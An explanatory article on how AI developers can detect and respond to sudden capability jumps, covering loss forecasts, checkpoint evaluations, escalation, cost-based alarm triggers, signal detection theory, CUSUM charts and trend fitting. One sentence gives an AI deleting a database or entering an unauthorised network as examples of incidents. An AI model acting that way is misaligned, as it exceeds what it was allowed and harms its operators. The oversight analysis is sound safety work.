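# Calibrating internal alarms about sudden capability jumps at AI developers

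## What is an internal alarm about a capability jump?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can usually predict roughly how good their next model will be by extending trends that have been fairly regular for years. Occasionally there is a *capability jump*, a rise in what a model can do that is clearly larger or faster than the earlier trend predicted. An *internal alarm* is any signal inside a developer that such a jump may have happened or be near. It may come from a number on a dashboard, a test, or an engineer who tries the new model and is surprised by what it can do.

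Alarms matter because safeguards take time to put in place, and a developer plans them for the model it expects. If a model suddenly becomes much better at breaking into computers or doing AI research, the developer may need to tighten security, monitor the model more closely or halt training. If the alarm comes late, people are already using the model without those safeguards. If it goes off at every small fluctuation, it wastes staff time and computing time, and staff eventually start to ignore it. Calibrating an alarm means finding a sensible setting between these two failures.

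### How developers make a model, and where a jump can first show

A large language model starts as a huge set of numbers with no skill. In *pretraining*, software repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing. Engineers track the *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The earliest possible alarm is therefore a loss curve that drops below its forecast during the run.

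Engineers also save copies of the model at intervals. Each copy, called a *checkpoint*, is a working model, so staff can test it and compare it with the previous one before the final model is finished.

Next comes *reinforcement learning*, in which the model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. Much of its skill at science problems and writing code comes from this stage, which pretraining loss does not measure. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, gives figures from Kaplan's essay that show the difference. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. (AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a single score for general ability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.) The differences are larger among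 OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 12 points lower, so an alarm based on loss alone would have given a developer no warning of o1 or o3.

*Evaluations* are the tests that staff run on checkpoints and finished models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes one that the company repeats at every release. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Because the goal and scoring stay fixed, staff can compare each model's result with the last.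 Unless staff also run the test on checkpoints, it can warn them only once per release, and late.

Employees work with a model before the public sees it. Anthropic's charts, for example, give Mythos Preview separate entries for internal access and release. Daily work reveals things that no test covers. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computers. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days. One such story is weak evidence, but several in a week, from people who had watched the previous model fail at the same kind of problem, would deserve a closer look.

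Then comes release, when outsiders get their first try, after every earlier chance to notice has gone by.

### What counts as a jump

Ordinary progress in AI is already fast, so a model that is much better than last year's does not necessarily represent a capability jump. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a person would need, has been doubling about every four months, or increasing eightfold in a year. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed software tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour ones. That gain matches the trend, so it does not count as a jump by this measure.

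The answer changes if the trend line starts from a different model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared Opus 4.6 with its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.5, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra puts Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later. A four-month doubling would have brought it to a little under eight hours, but it measured about twelve. The 95% confidence interval on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 could have been right on trend or far above it.

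A claim that a model's capabilities have jumped depends on the yardstick, the starting date and the margin of error, and an alarm that leaves these out is hard to check. Mythos Preview is the main example. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds the jump its title describes, but allows that the model may simply have used more computing power than the trend assumed, or that Anthropic's internal scores run high. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports outside estimates that put the same model on trend on Epoch's public index.

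Capabilities can also jump in level, with a single model far above the trend line and its successors back on it, or in pace, with each new model only a little better than expected but the line itself bending upwards. A threshold on one score will catch a jump in level but may well miss a jump in pace, since no single model looks alarming. Anthropic's rules contain a trigger for a jump in pace, which can't be assessed from one test result. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that, under the policy in force since July 2026, this trigger requires the company to see or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, with AI's own contribution as a plausible cause.

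A capability jump is also different from a safety incident. An incident is something a system did, such as deleting a database or breaking into a network it wasn't authorised to enter. A jump is a change in what a system could do, and it can happen without any misbehaviour. A mediocre model can also cause an incident without any jump, but an incident is evidence of a jump if it took skills that no earlier model had. Staff respond to an incident by first containing the damage, whereas with a suspected jump they first have to find out whether the measurement is right.

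### Where alarms come from and where they go

An alarm comes from a tracked metric, a scheduled test, or a person who notices something. A tracked metric is a number that staff follow more or less continuously, such as loss or the share of research work that AI agents do. Anthropic has all three sources. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined the company's February 2026 risk report, lists the unpublished evidence behind that report: internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, test suites for AI research ability, and a survey of how staff use the models.

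Metrics, tests and people fail in different ways. Metrics run continuously, but they cover only what somebody thought to count, as the loss figures show. Test results are easier to interpret, but once models score near the top, a test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. People notice things that nobody designed a test for, but they are poor at quantifying them. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as with no AI, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) thought the survey behind the February report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

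An alarm from any source has to go through several stages before it is useful. The first is *detection*, such as when an engineer sees a half-trained checkpoint solve a set of problems that the forecast put six months away. The engineer then makes a *report* to someone responsible for handling alarms. The next stage is *triage*, the first sorting of an alarm by how likely it is to be real and how urgent it is. Triage starts with checks for ordinary explanations, such as answers leaking into the training data, a recent change to the scoring script, or the model getting more attempts than usual. If the result survives these checks, someone makes a *decision*, perhaps to run further tests, restrict access to the checkpoint or pause the run, and the *action* follows. Staff should later conduct a *review* to record whether the jump was real and whether the alarm could have come sooner.

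*Escalation* means passing an alarm to someone with more authority to act on it. It can happen at any point along this route, and more than once, since the engineer and the engineer's manager may both lack the authority to stop a training run. Delays in escalation matter as much as delays in detection. If a colleague spots a jump on day 1, half the company gets the model on day 5, and nobody reads the colleague's message until day 20, the effect is much the same as if nobody had spotted the jump.

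### The four outcomes, and two meanings of "calibrated"

Either a jump has happened or it hasn't, and either an alarm went off in time or it didn't. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | A jump has happened | No jump has happened |
|---|---|---|
| **An alarm in time** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No alarm, or one too late** | Miss | Correct silence |

The alarm's *sensitivity* is the share of real jumps that end in the "hit" box, and its *specificity* is the share of non-jumps that end in "correct silence." Raising the sensitivity generally lowers the specificity somewhat, because a looser trigger responds to more noise as well as more real jumps.

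The table is hard to fill in because misses are harder to identify than false alarms. False alarms usually leave a record because someone checked them, but misses leave none until someone goes back to look, and even then it may remain unclear whether there was a miss. For example, on 5 November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If they had, that was a miss, and even an outside team with unusual access had established only that it was plausible nearly four months later.

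"Calibrated" has two meanings here. Applied to probabilities, it means that they match how often things happen, so about 30% of the alarms that a team rates 30% likely to be real should prove real. Judging this takes a record of many cases. In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of software task that the best model would manage by the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks she thought those numbers were much too conservative. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see four results in ten fall outside such a range, so one miss doesn't show poor calibration. Repeated misses in the same direction would be stronger evidence, and she acknowledges an earlier one with the word "again" in her title.

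The other meaning concerns the trigger, the point at which a signal becomes an alarm that someone must act on. A well-calibrated trigger reflects how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Good probabilities do not guarantee a good trigger. Suppose a team rates twenty separate signals at 10% each, and two of them turn out to be real jumps. Its probabilities matched the outcomes, but if it escalates only signals it rates above 50%, it misses both jumps. A team with crude probabilities may still do fine if it sets its trigger low and its checks take little effort.

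### Why outsiders find out late

All this happens inside companies, where the models are ahead of those the public can use. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a late-November report for Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than any they sell. One sign of this was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had stood for more than 150 years. Most people first learned what that model could do from the proof.

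Public tracking starts later still. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a widely used record of the length of tasks that models can complete. It covers public models, and METR warns that it may measure a model some time after release or not at all. Formal risk assessments have a similar lag because the current standard, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is to assess a single model when it is publicly deployed. For its own risk report earlier in 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it calls this access unprecedented.

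Someone who sees only a developer's public models can reason carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion about its pace of progress. METR's autumn investigation found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) looks at the same data with and without the internal models. He concedes that, on public models alone, one could argue for a single step up at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but writes that this explanation no longer holds once the internal models are included.

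Even the published findings are incomplete. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial worry, but because of the redactions, readers have to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

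Anthropic accepts that the public needs more information, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three figures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These would help an outsider judge the pace of development, but they would not show that a new checkpoint had far exceeded its forecast. The company also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access to data comparable to what its own risk teams have. Until they are in place, a warning about an unreleased model has to come from an employee or from an outsider the company has chosen to give access.

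## How sensitive should an alarm be?

Suppose a half-trained checkpoint scores well above its forecast, and the team investigating it estimates a 10% chance of a real jump. The team can carry on or order a hold, which means pausing the training run and keeping other staff off the checkpoint until testing is complete. The hold would be unnecessary nine times out of ten. Whether a 10% chance justifies it depends on how bad an unnecessary hold is compared with missing a real jump.

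### The trigger as a ratio of costs

Let C_false be the cost of a needless hold, C_miss the cost of missing a real jump, and p the probability that the jump is real. A team that orders a hold is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. A team that carries on is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. The hold is the cheaper choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

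If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless hold, the trigger is a probability of 1/51, or just under 2%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. The team with the 10% estimate should order a hold if it thinks a miss is more than nine times as bad as a needless hold.

Weather forecasters use nearly the same rule. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, write it as p > C/L, where C is the cost of precautions, which people pay whether or not the storm comes, and L is the loss if the storm catches them unprepared. In their example, based on Aesop's shepherd boy, each cry costs the village $60, because six villagers lose an hour's work at $10 each. A wolf that eats three sheep at $200 each costs the village $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of one, even though up to nine in ten of his cries might then be false. A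 high proportion of false alarms therefore doesn't by itself show that a trigger is bad.

### From a test score to a probability

The formula needs a probability, but a test produces a score. Signal detection theory connects the two. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in a 1966 textbook. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains it using eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who lowers the cutoff diagnoses more of the patients with glaucoma, but also more healthy people. Checkpoint scores overlap in the same way, since an ordinary checkpoint can by chance outscore one whose capabilities have really jumped.

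A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real cases caught against the share of healthy cases flagged, for every possible cutoff. Changing the cutoff only moves the user along the curve, while a better test raises the whole curve. In an example from Swets and colleagues on breast cancer screening, acting on a 5% chance of cancer might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2% might catch 95 and flag 50.

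Suppose a developer tests 40 checkpoints a year, two of which are real jumps, and a looser cutoff would catch an extra 0.3 jumps a year but add 11.4 false alarms. Loosening the cutoff is worthwhile if a miss is more than 38 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer makes the same kind of choice when it decides how far below a capability threshold to set an alert threshold, except that this safety buffer is measured in units of test score.

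The general rule is to keep loosening the cutoff until the slope of the curve falls to

(share of non-jumps / share of jumps) × (C_false / C_miss)

The slope at any point is also a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that score for a real jump divided by its probability for an ordinary checkpoint. With a base rate of 5% and a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule sets the threshold ratio at 19 × 1/50, or 0.38. Because this is below 1, the developer should order a hold even on some scores that are more typical of an ordinary model. The 5% chance of a jump before any test already exceeds the 2% trigger, so the sensible default is to hold each checkpoint until a test clears it. If only one checkpoint in a thousand were a real jump, the threshold would be about 20, and a hold would need strong evidence.

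Where nobody sets a common cutoff, people use their own. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using another technique. Some technicians flagged none of the uncracked specimens, and others flagged nearly all of them. Skill explained some of the differences, but Swets and colleagues also saw no sign that anyone controlled where technicians drew the line. A developer whose teams each decide privately what is worth reporting probably has a milder version of this problem.

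### What an alarm is worth when jumps are rare

If the same developer, with 40 checkpoints a year and a base rate of 5%, uses a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the test will catch an average of 1.8 of the two real jumps each year. It will also flag an average of 3.8 of the 38 ordinary checkpoints. Only 1.8 of the 5.6 alarms are real, which is a positive predictive value of 32%, so about two alarms in three are false even though the test classifies 90% of checkpoints correctly.

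The natural way to reduce false alarms is to add a second test. Suppose it has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors are independent of the first test's. If the developer orders a hold only when both tests flag a checkpoint, hits fall to 1.62 a year, false alarms fall to 0.19, and the positive predictive value rises to 90%. But misses almost double, from 0.2 to 0.38 a year. The developer could instead run both tests on every checkpoint and order a hold when either flags it. The last column below totals the harm from errors, counting each needless hold as 1 and each miss as 50.

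| Hold when | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first test flags | 1.80 | 0.20 | 3.80 | 32% | 13.8 |
| Both tests flag | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 90% | 19.2 |
| Either test flags | 1.98 | 0.02 | 5.51 | 26% | 6.5 |

Requiring confirmation from a second test produces the most trustworthy alarms, but it has the worst overall result of the three rules because it misses more real jumps. It beats relying on the first test alone only if a miss is less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that ratio, a clean second result isn't reassuring enough, because a checkpoint that fails the first test and passes the second still has nearly a 5% chance of being a real jump, well above a 2% trigger. The table leaves out the extra work under the "either" rule, which requires staff to run the second test 40 times a year instead of about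 six.

An alarm can still be untrustworthy after a second test confirms it. Swets and colleagues describe HIV screening among a company's employees, about three in a thousand of whom carry the virus. By 1991 estimates, an employee who tested positive on both the best screening test and the best confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of being infected.

These sums also assume that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, which is optimistic for two tests of the same model. Suppose half of the first test's false alarms come from answers that leaked into the training data, and the second test draws on the same leaked material. The second test then repeats all 1.9 of those false alarms, along with about 0.1 of the others, and the positive predictive value of a double alarm drops from 90% to 45%. Shared misses weaken the "either" rule. If both tests use tasks too short to reveal the new ability,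 they miss the same jumps, and misses stay near 0.2 a year instead of falling to 0.02. A second test that uses different tasks and a different team may therefore be more useful than one that is more accurate on its own. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) allows for this problem by modeling an intelligence analyst whose signals may be independent or correlated, and who must decide whether to alert a superior now or wait to learn more.

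### Adding up small surprises

So far each checkpoint has stood alone, but a jump in pace may show up only across several of them. Factories faced the same difficulty with machines that slowly drift out of adjustment. The statistician Walter Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when one measurement falls outside fixed limits. It ignores everything that came before, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain, and this can make it slow to catch small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed keeping a running total instead, now known as the CUSUM, for cumulative sum:

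Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here xₜ is the amount by which checkpoint t beats its forecast, in units of the usual forecast error. The constant k is subtracted at each checkpoint so that the total drifts back towards zero when there is only ordinary noise. The total can't go below zero, which prevents a run of below-forecast checkpoints from masking a later rise. The usual choice for k is half the shift one wants to catch (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*), so k would be 0.5 for catching models that beat their forecasts by one unit on average.

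In this invented series, h is 3.5 and the models start to outrun their forecasts at the fifth checkpoint.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xₜ | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Sₜ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The total passes 3.5 at the tenth checkpoint. No single score is more than 1.6 above forecast, so a Shewhart chart with its conventional limit of 3 would not have raised an alarm. The forecasts have to come from the old trend, because if staff refit the trend line after every model, the forecasts rise to match the faster pace and the scores no longer exceed them.

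Raising h makes false alarms much rarer but slows detection only modestly. In Bourazas's tables for k = 0.5, an h of 2.85 produces a false alarm every 100 checkpoints on average, and an h of 5.07 produces one every 1,000. By the standard approximation, detecting a one-unit shift takes an average of about 6 checkpoints at the lower setting and 10.5 at the higher. For a developer with 40 checkpoints a year, the higher setting reduces false alarms from one every two and a half years to one every 25, and delays detection of the shift by about six weeks. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on what people could do with the model in that time.

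At least in theory, no rule offers a better trade-off between detection delay and false alarms than Page's CUSUM. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) judged rules by their worst-case delay for a given average time between false alarms, and showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become very rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by that standard.

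The simpler Shewhart chart is slightly faster than the CUSUM at detecting large, sudden changes. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the two with the CUSUM's k set to 0.5 and h to 5. On average, the Shewhart chart takes 2.0 observations to detect a three-unit shift and the CUSUM takes 2.6. For a one-unit shift, the CUSUM takes about 10 and the Shewhart chart takes 44, even though the Shewhart chart also gives more false alarms. Factories often run both, and a developer could do the same, with a limit on single scores to detect jumps in level and a running total to detect jumps in pace.

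The guarantees rest on assumptions that AI training doesn't meet well. One is that each observation is independent of the last, but successive checkpoints from one training run share data, code and quirks. Bourazas shows that if neighbouring observations have a correlation of 0.5, a chart designed for one false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38. At 40 checkpoints a year, our developer would expect a false alarm about every five years and get one about every year. The usual fix is to model the correlation and apply the CUSUM to what the model doesn't explain, but that takes a long record of normal behaviour. Very small shifts take too long to detect to be useful in any case. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, a shift a tenth the size of the noise takes about 500 observations to detect, or more than twelve years for our developer, using a different rule that is optimal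 under its own assumptions.

### When people remember the false alarms

The cost formula counts a false alarm as one wasted hold, but a false alarm may also make people slower to respond to the next alarm. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) includes this effect in a model of warning systems. The model covers the signals, the consequences, and people's response, which depends on their memory of how good earlier alerts were. Waiting for stronger signals produces fewer false alerts but leaves less time to act, and the model finds the best warning threshold given both effects. If people do respond less after false alarms, that threshold is less sensitive than the one the cost formula gives.

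Roulston and Smith worked out how much less sensitive an alarm should be in a simple case. Suppose the proportion of people who act on a warning equals the trigger, so that a forecaster who warns at 10% gets 10% of people to act. Suppose also that precautions cost almost nothing compared with the loss. The ordinary rule would then put the trigger close to zero, but hardly anyone would act. The loss avoided is proportional to p × (1 − p²), where p is now the trigger, and it is greatest at 1/√3, or about 58%. That is close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather, a figure that looks far too high under the ordinary rule.

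With more patient users, the shift is smaller but still large. In one version, about 40% of people act on warnings when the trigger is 1%, and 79% do when it is 30%. If precautions cost 1% of the loss, the ordinary rule sets the trigger at 1%, but the best setting is around 30%, which cuts the expected cost by more than half.

A developer shouldn't copy either number, because both come from cases in which forecasts of 90% are about as common as forecasts of 10%. When confident forecasts are rare and users are intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith find that raising the trigger saves less than 5%, because users who wait for a near-certain forecast almost never get one. Early signs of a capability jump probably fit this second case better. Nobody has measured how the trigger affects compliance among AI developers' staff, and evidence from other fields on whether false alarms weaken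 response is mixed.

Two other remedies leave the trigger unchanged. One is to make the first hold automatic, so that it happens however tired of alarms the managers are. A company can do this, whereas a weather service can only advise people. The other is to explain each false alarm to the people it inconvenienced, which takes little effort. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note on public warnings, that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. Neither remedy helps if the alarm goes to the wrong person. Lakats and Paté-Cornell (2004) argue in *Organizational warning systems* that the problem inside organisations includes getting an accurate signal to the appropriate decision-maker, as well as what that person can do about it.

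### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody knows the base rate of capability jumps, and estimates of rare events depend heavily on what people choose to count. Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes her 1990 study of the space shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The study used data from the first 33 flights and on poorly bonded tiles that technicians had found during maintenance, and it estimated the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought this was too high and asked a contractor to redo the analysis. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight, only one in 68 flights, and estimated the risk at 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, and the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000. A developer can similarly count either released models that broke the trend, which are very few, or checkpoints that beat their forecasts,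 which are plentiful but noisy.

The decision is often less fragile than the estimate. In the first test from the worked example, where a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to order a hold when the test flags a checkpoint and carry on when it doesn't. That holds for any base rate between about 0.2% and 15%. At a base rate of 5%, the same policy is best whether a miss is 3 times or 150 times as bad as a false alarm, so people who disagree widely about how bad a miss would be can still agree on what to do with a single test result.

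When the first test raises an alarm and the second finds nothing, the chance of a real jump is a little under 5%. Someone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should still want a hold, but someone who thinks it is 10 times as bad should not. Arguing about which test to believe won't settle their disagreement, because they may agree on the probability.

Real jumps are also rare, which is a harder problem to fix. At two a year, a developer would see about ten in five years. A test that truly had only 70% sensitivity would still have roughly a 15% chance of catching at least nine of them and looking excellent. Forecasters are just as hard to score. Suppose one forecaster's "30%" alarms are real 30% of the time and another's are real half the time. Telling the two apart with the usual statistical confidence would take about 40 alarms. This developer would need seven years to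 collect that many, and by then its models and tests would have changed completely.

Even the few recorded cases may be mislabeled. Swets and colleagues warn against using the test being evaluated to help decide which cases were real. An AI developer could easily do this by having staff confirm a jump with the same benchmarks that raised the alarm, which would make the benchmarks seem more accurate than they are. Investigating a few quiet checkpoints at random each year could reveal misses that left no record, though at 0.2 misses a year, finding one would take luck.

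### Should the trigger lean towards caution?

A precautionary trigger is one that a developer deliberately sets low because it can't rule out a very harmful miss. The main reason to use one is that a false alarm is easier to correct than a miss. A manager can lift a needless hold a week later, but nobody can recall a stolen model or undo an attack it helped carry out.

Uncertainty about the harm from a miss also lowers the trigger. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a miss is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm and a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times as harmful. The average ratio is 109, which gives a trigger below 1%, whereas the most likely ratio would give 9%. On this view, a hold that finds nothing can still have been the right decision. Mackie compares warnings to fire insurance, which is still worth buying if the house doesn't burn down.

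The same reasoning becomes useless if taken too far. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the trigger is 0.01%. But in the worked example, a checkpoint that passes the first test still has a 0.6% chance of being a real jump, so the developer would have to hold every checkpoint whatever the result, and might as well not run the test. In aircraft inspection, weighing lives against dollars suggests flagging anything that might be a crack, but Swets and colleagues point out that cracks are so rare that even fairly strict cutoffs tend to produce an unworkable number of false positives.

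Critics of low triggers can add that a needless hold may do more harm than it seems to. A careful company that stops repeatedly may fall behind a less careful one, and the tenth hold of the year probably uses up more goodwill than the first. These harms are as speculative as the harm from a catastrophic miss, but leaving them out would bias the formula toward low triggers.

The precautionary argument seems strongest for responses that are cheap and easy to reverse, and it weakens as the response gets longer and more expensive. This suggests having more than one response. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker can set two or three thresholds at once, each tied to a stronger action. In their account, law schools similarly presume to admit applicants above one score, presume to reject those below a lower one, and look closely at the files in between.

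The same arithmetic sets the triggers for such a ladder. Compared with the step below, each step is worth taking when the extra harm it is likely to prevent outweighs its extra cost. In this invented example, a full hold costs one unit, and each step has its cost whether or not the jump is real, as in the weather forecasters' version of the rule.

| Response | Cost | Harm it prevents | Trigger if a miss costs 50 | Trigger if a miss costs 10 |
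|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest, and admit no new users for a day | 0.02 | 20% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Restrict use to a small testing group for a week | 0.2 | 60% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Full hold | 1 | 100% | 4% | 20% |

The ladder makes the disagreement much smaller over the earlier checkpoint that failed one test and passed the other, with its chance of nearly 5%. If the only choice is between a full hold and nothing, the triggers are 2% and 10%, so the more worried person wants a full hold and the less worried one wants to carry on as normal. With the ladder, the first still wants a full hold, but the second agrees to restrict the model to a small group for a week. Both also want further tests, which could resolve what remains of the disagreement. Roulston and Smith would have the forecaster report the probability itself instead of a bare warning. This suits a ladder because the people doing triage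 then don't need to guess how their managers weigh a miss against a delay.

A graduated response works only if its milder steps prevent enough of the harm while testing continues. If a model could do serious damage on its first day of wider use, blocking new users while existing users keep access may come too late, which is again a reason for an immediate full hold.

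## Can measurements show that a model has jumped ahead of the trend?

All of these triggers depend on measuring how far a checkpoint is above its forecast. That takes a scale for comparing models from different years and a trend line drawn before the new model existed. Developers mostly use two scales. One is an index built from many benchmarks, which requires a model that can already take tests. The other is pretraining loss, which engineers can read during the run. Both have shown progress speeding up at leading developers, but they give different dates for the speedup. OpenAI kept its loss figures private for about nine months after the loss trend began to bend.

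### One score from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is informative for only a few generations of models. Early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude exams, gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the version behind a mathematics index that it built for comparison with ECI. The chance that model i answers question j correctly is

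1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One extra unit of ability raises that to 73%, two units to 88% and four to 98%. Software adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the predicted results match the real ones as closely as possible. No model has to take every test. If one model shares some questions with a second, and the second shares others with a third, the fit can place all three on one scale.

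The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. AECI is a separate index based on the same idea, and its scores differ slightly. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on AECI and about 147 on Epoch's public index. Epoch has estimated that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year, so a two-point difference equals about six weeks of progress. Comparing an AECI score with the public trend line may introduce an error of that size.

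The same conversion turns any lead into time. A model six points above a trend of 16.6 points a year is a little over four months early. If the trend is 29 points a year, the model is two and a half months early.

### Fitting a line with a bend

To test for a change of pace, an analyst fits the scores with two straight pieces that meet at a breakpoint:

y = c + βt + δ × max(0, t − τ)

The score y rises by β points a year until the breakpoint τ, and by β + δ points a year afterwards. The *slope ratio* is the new rate divided by the old one, (β + δ)/β. If the score rises by 15 points a year before the breakpoint and 30 points a year after it, the ratio is 2.

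The two pieces of this line have to meet, so a jump in level can look like a jump in pace. For example, suppose a trend rises 15 points a year and a new model lands six points above it, two months after a predecessor that was exactly on it. The line has to climb those extra six points in two months, which adds 36 points a year to the slope and gives a ratio of 3.4. If later models stay six points above the old trend, the ratio measured over the following year drops to about 1.4. A ratio of 3 or 4 right after one strong model is therefore weak evidence that the pace has changed, though it may be good evidence that this model is unusual.

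Anthropic ran a test of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The calculation reportedly placed about 300 models on the AECI scale, tried three breakpoints and gave slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The model's *System Card* (7 April 2026) describes the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, a ratio of 2. The lowest result is just under that and the highest is more than double it, so whether the model crossed the threshold depends largely on the choice of breakpoint. The error bars were also wide, because few benchmarks were hard enough for a model this strong.

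Anthropic accepted that the gains were above trend but attributed them to something other than AI speeding up its own research. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The published test gave a late warning. Anthropic had seen signs during training that the model would be very strong, and staff were using a first version widely from 24 February, six weeks before the card came out.

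Outside estimates from the same month put the bend in a different place. Epoch compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of them: ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. The best fit used two lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Because the two lines don't have to meet, this fit can show a change of level separately from a change of pace. But several other curves fit almost as well, and Epoch declined to name a precise growth rate.

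Even the date of this better-documented bend is uncertain. Epoch AI dates a 90% speed-up on ECI to April 2024 and a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons to October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, several months after April, so if reasoning models caused the ECI speed-up, the fitted April date is too early.

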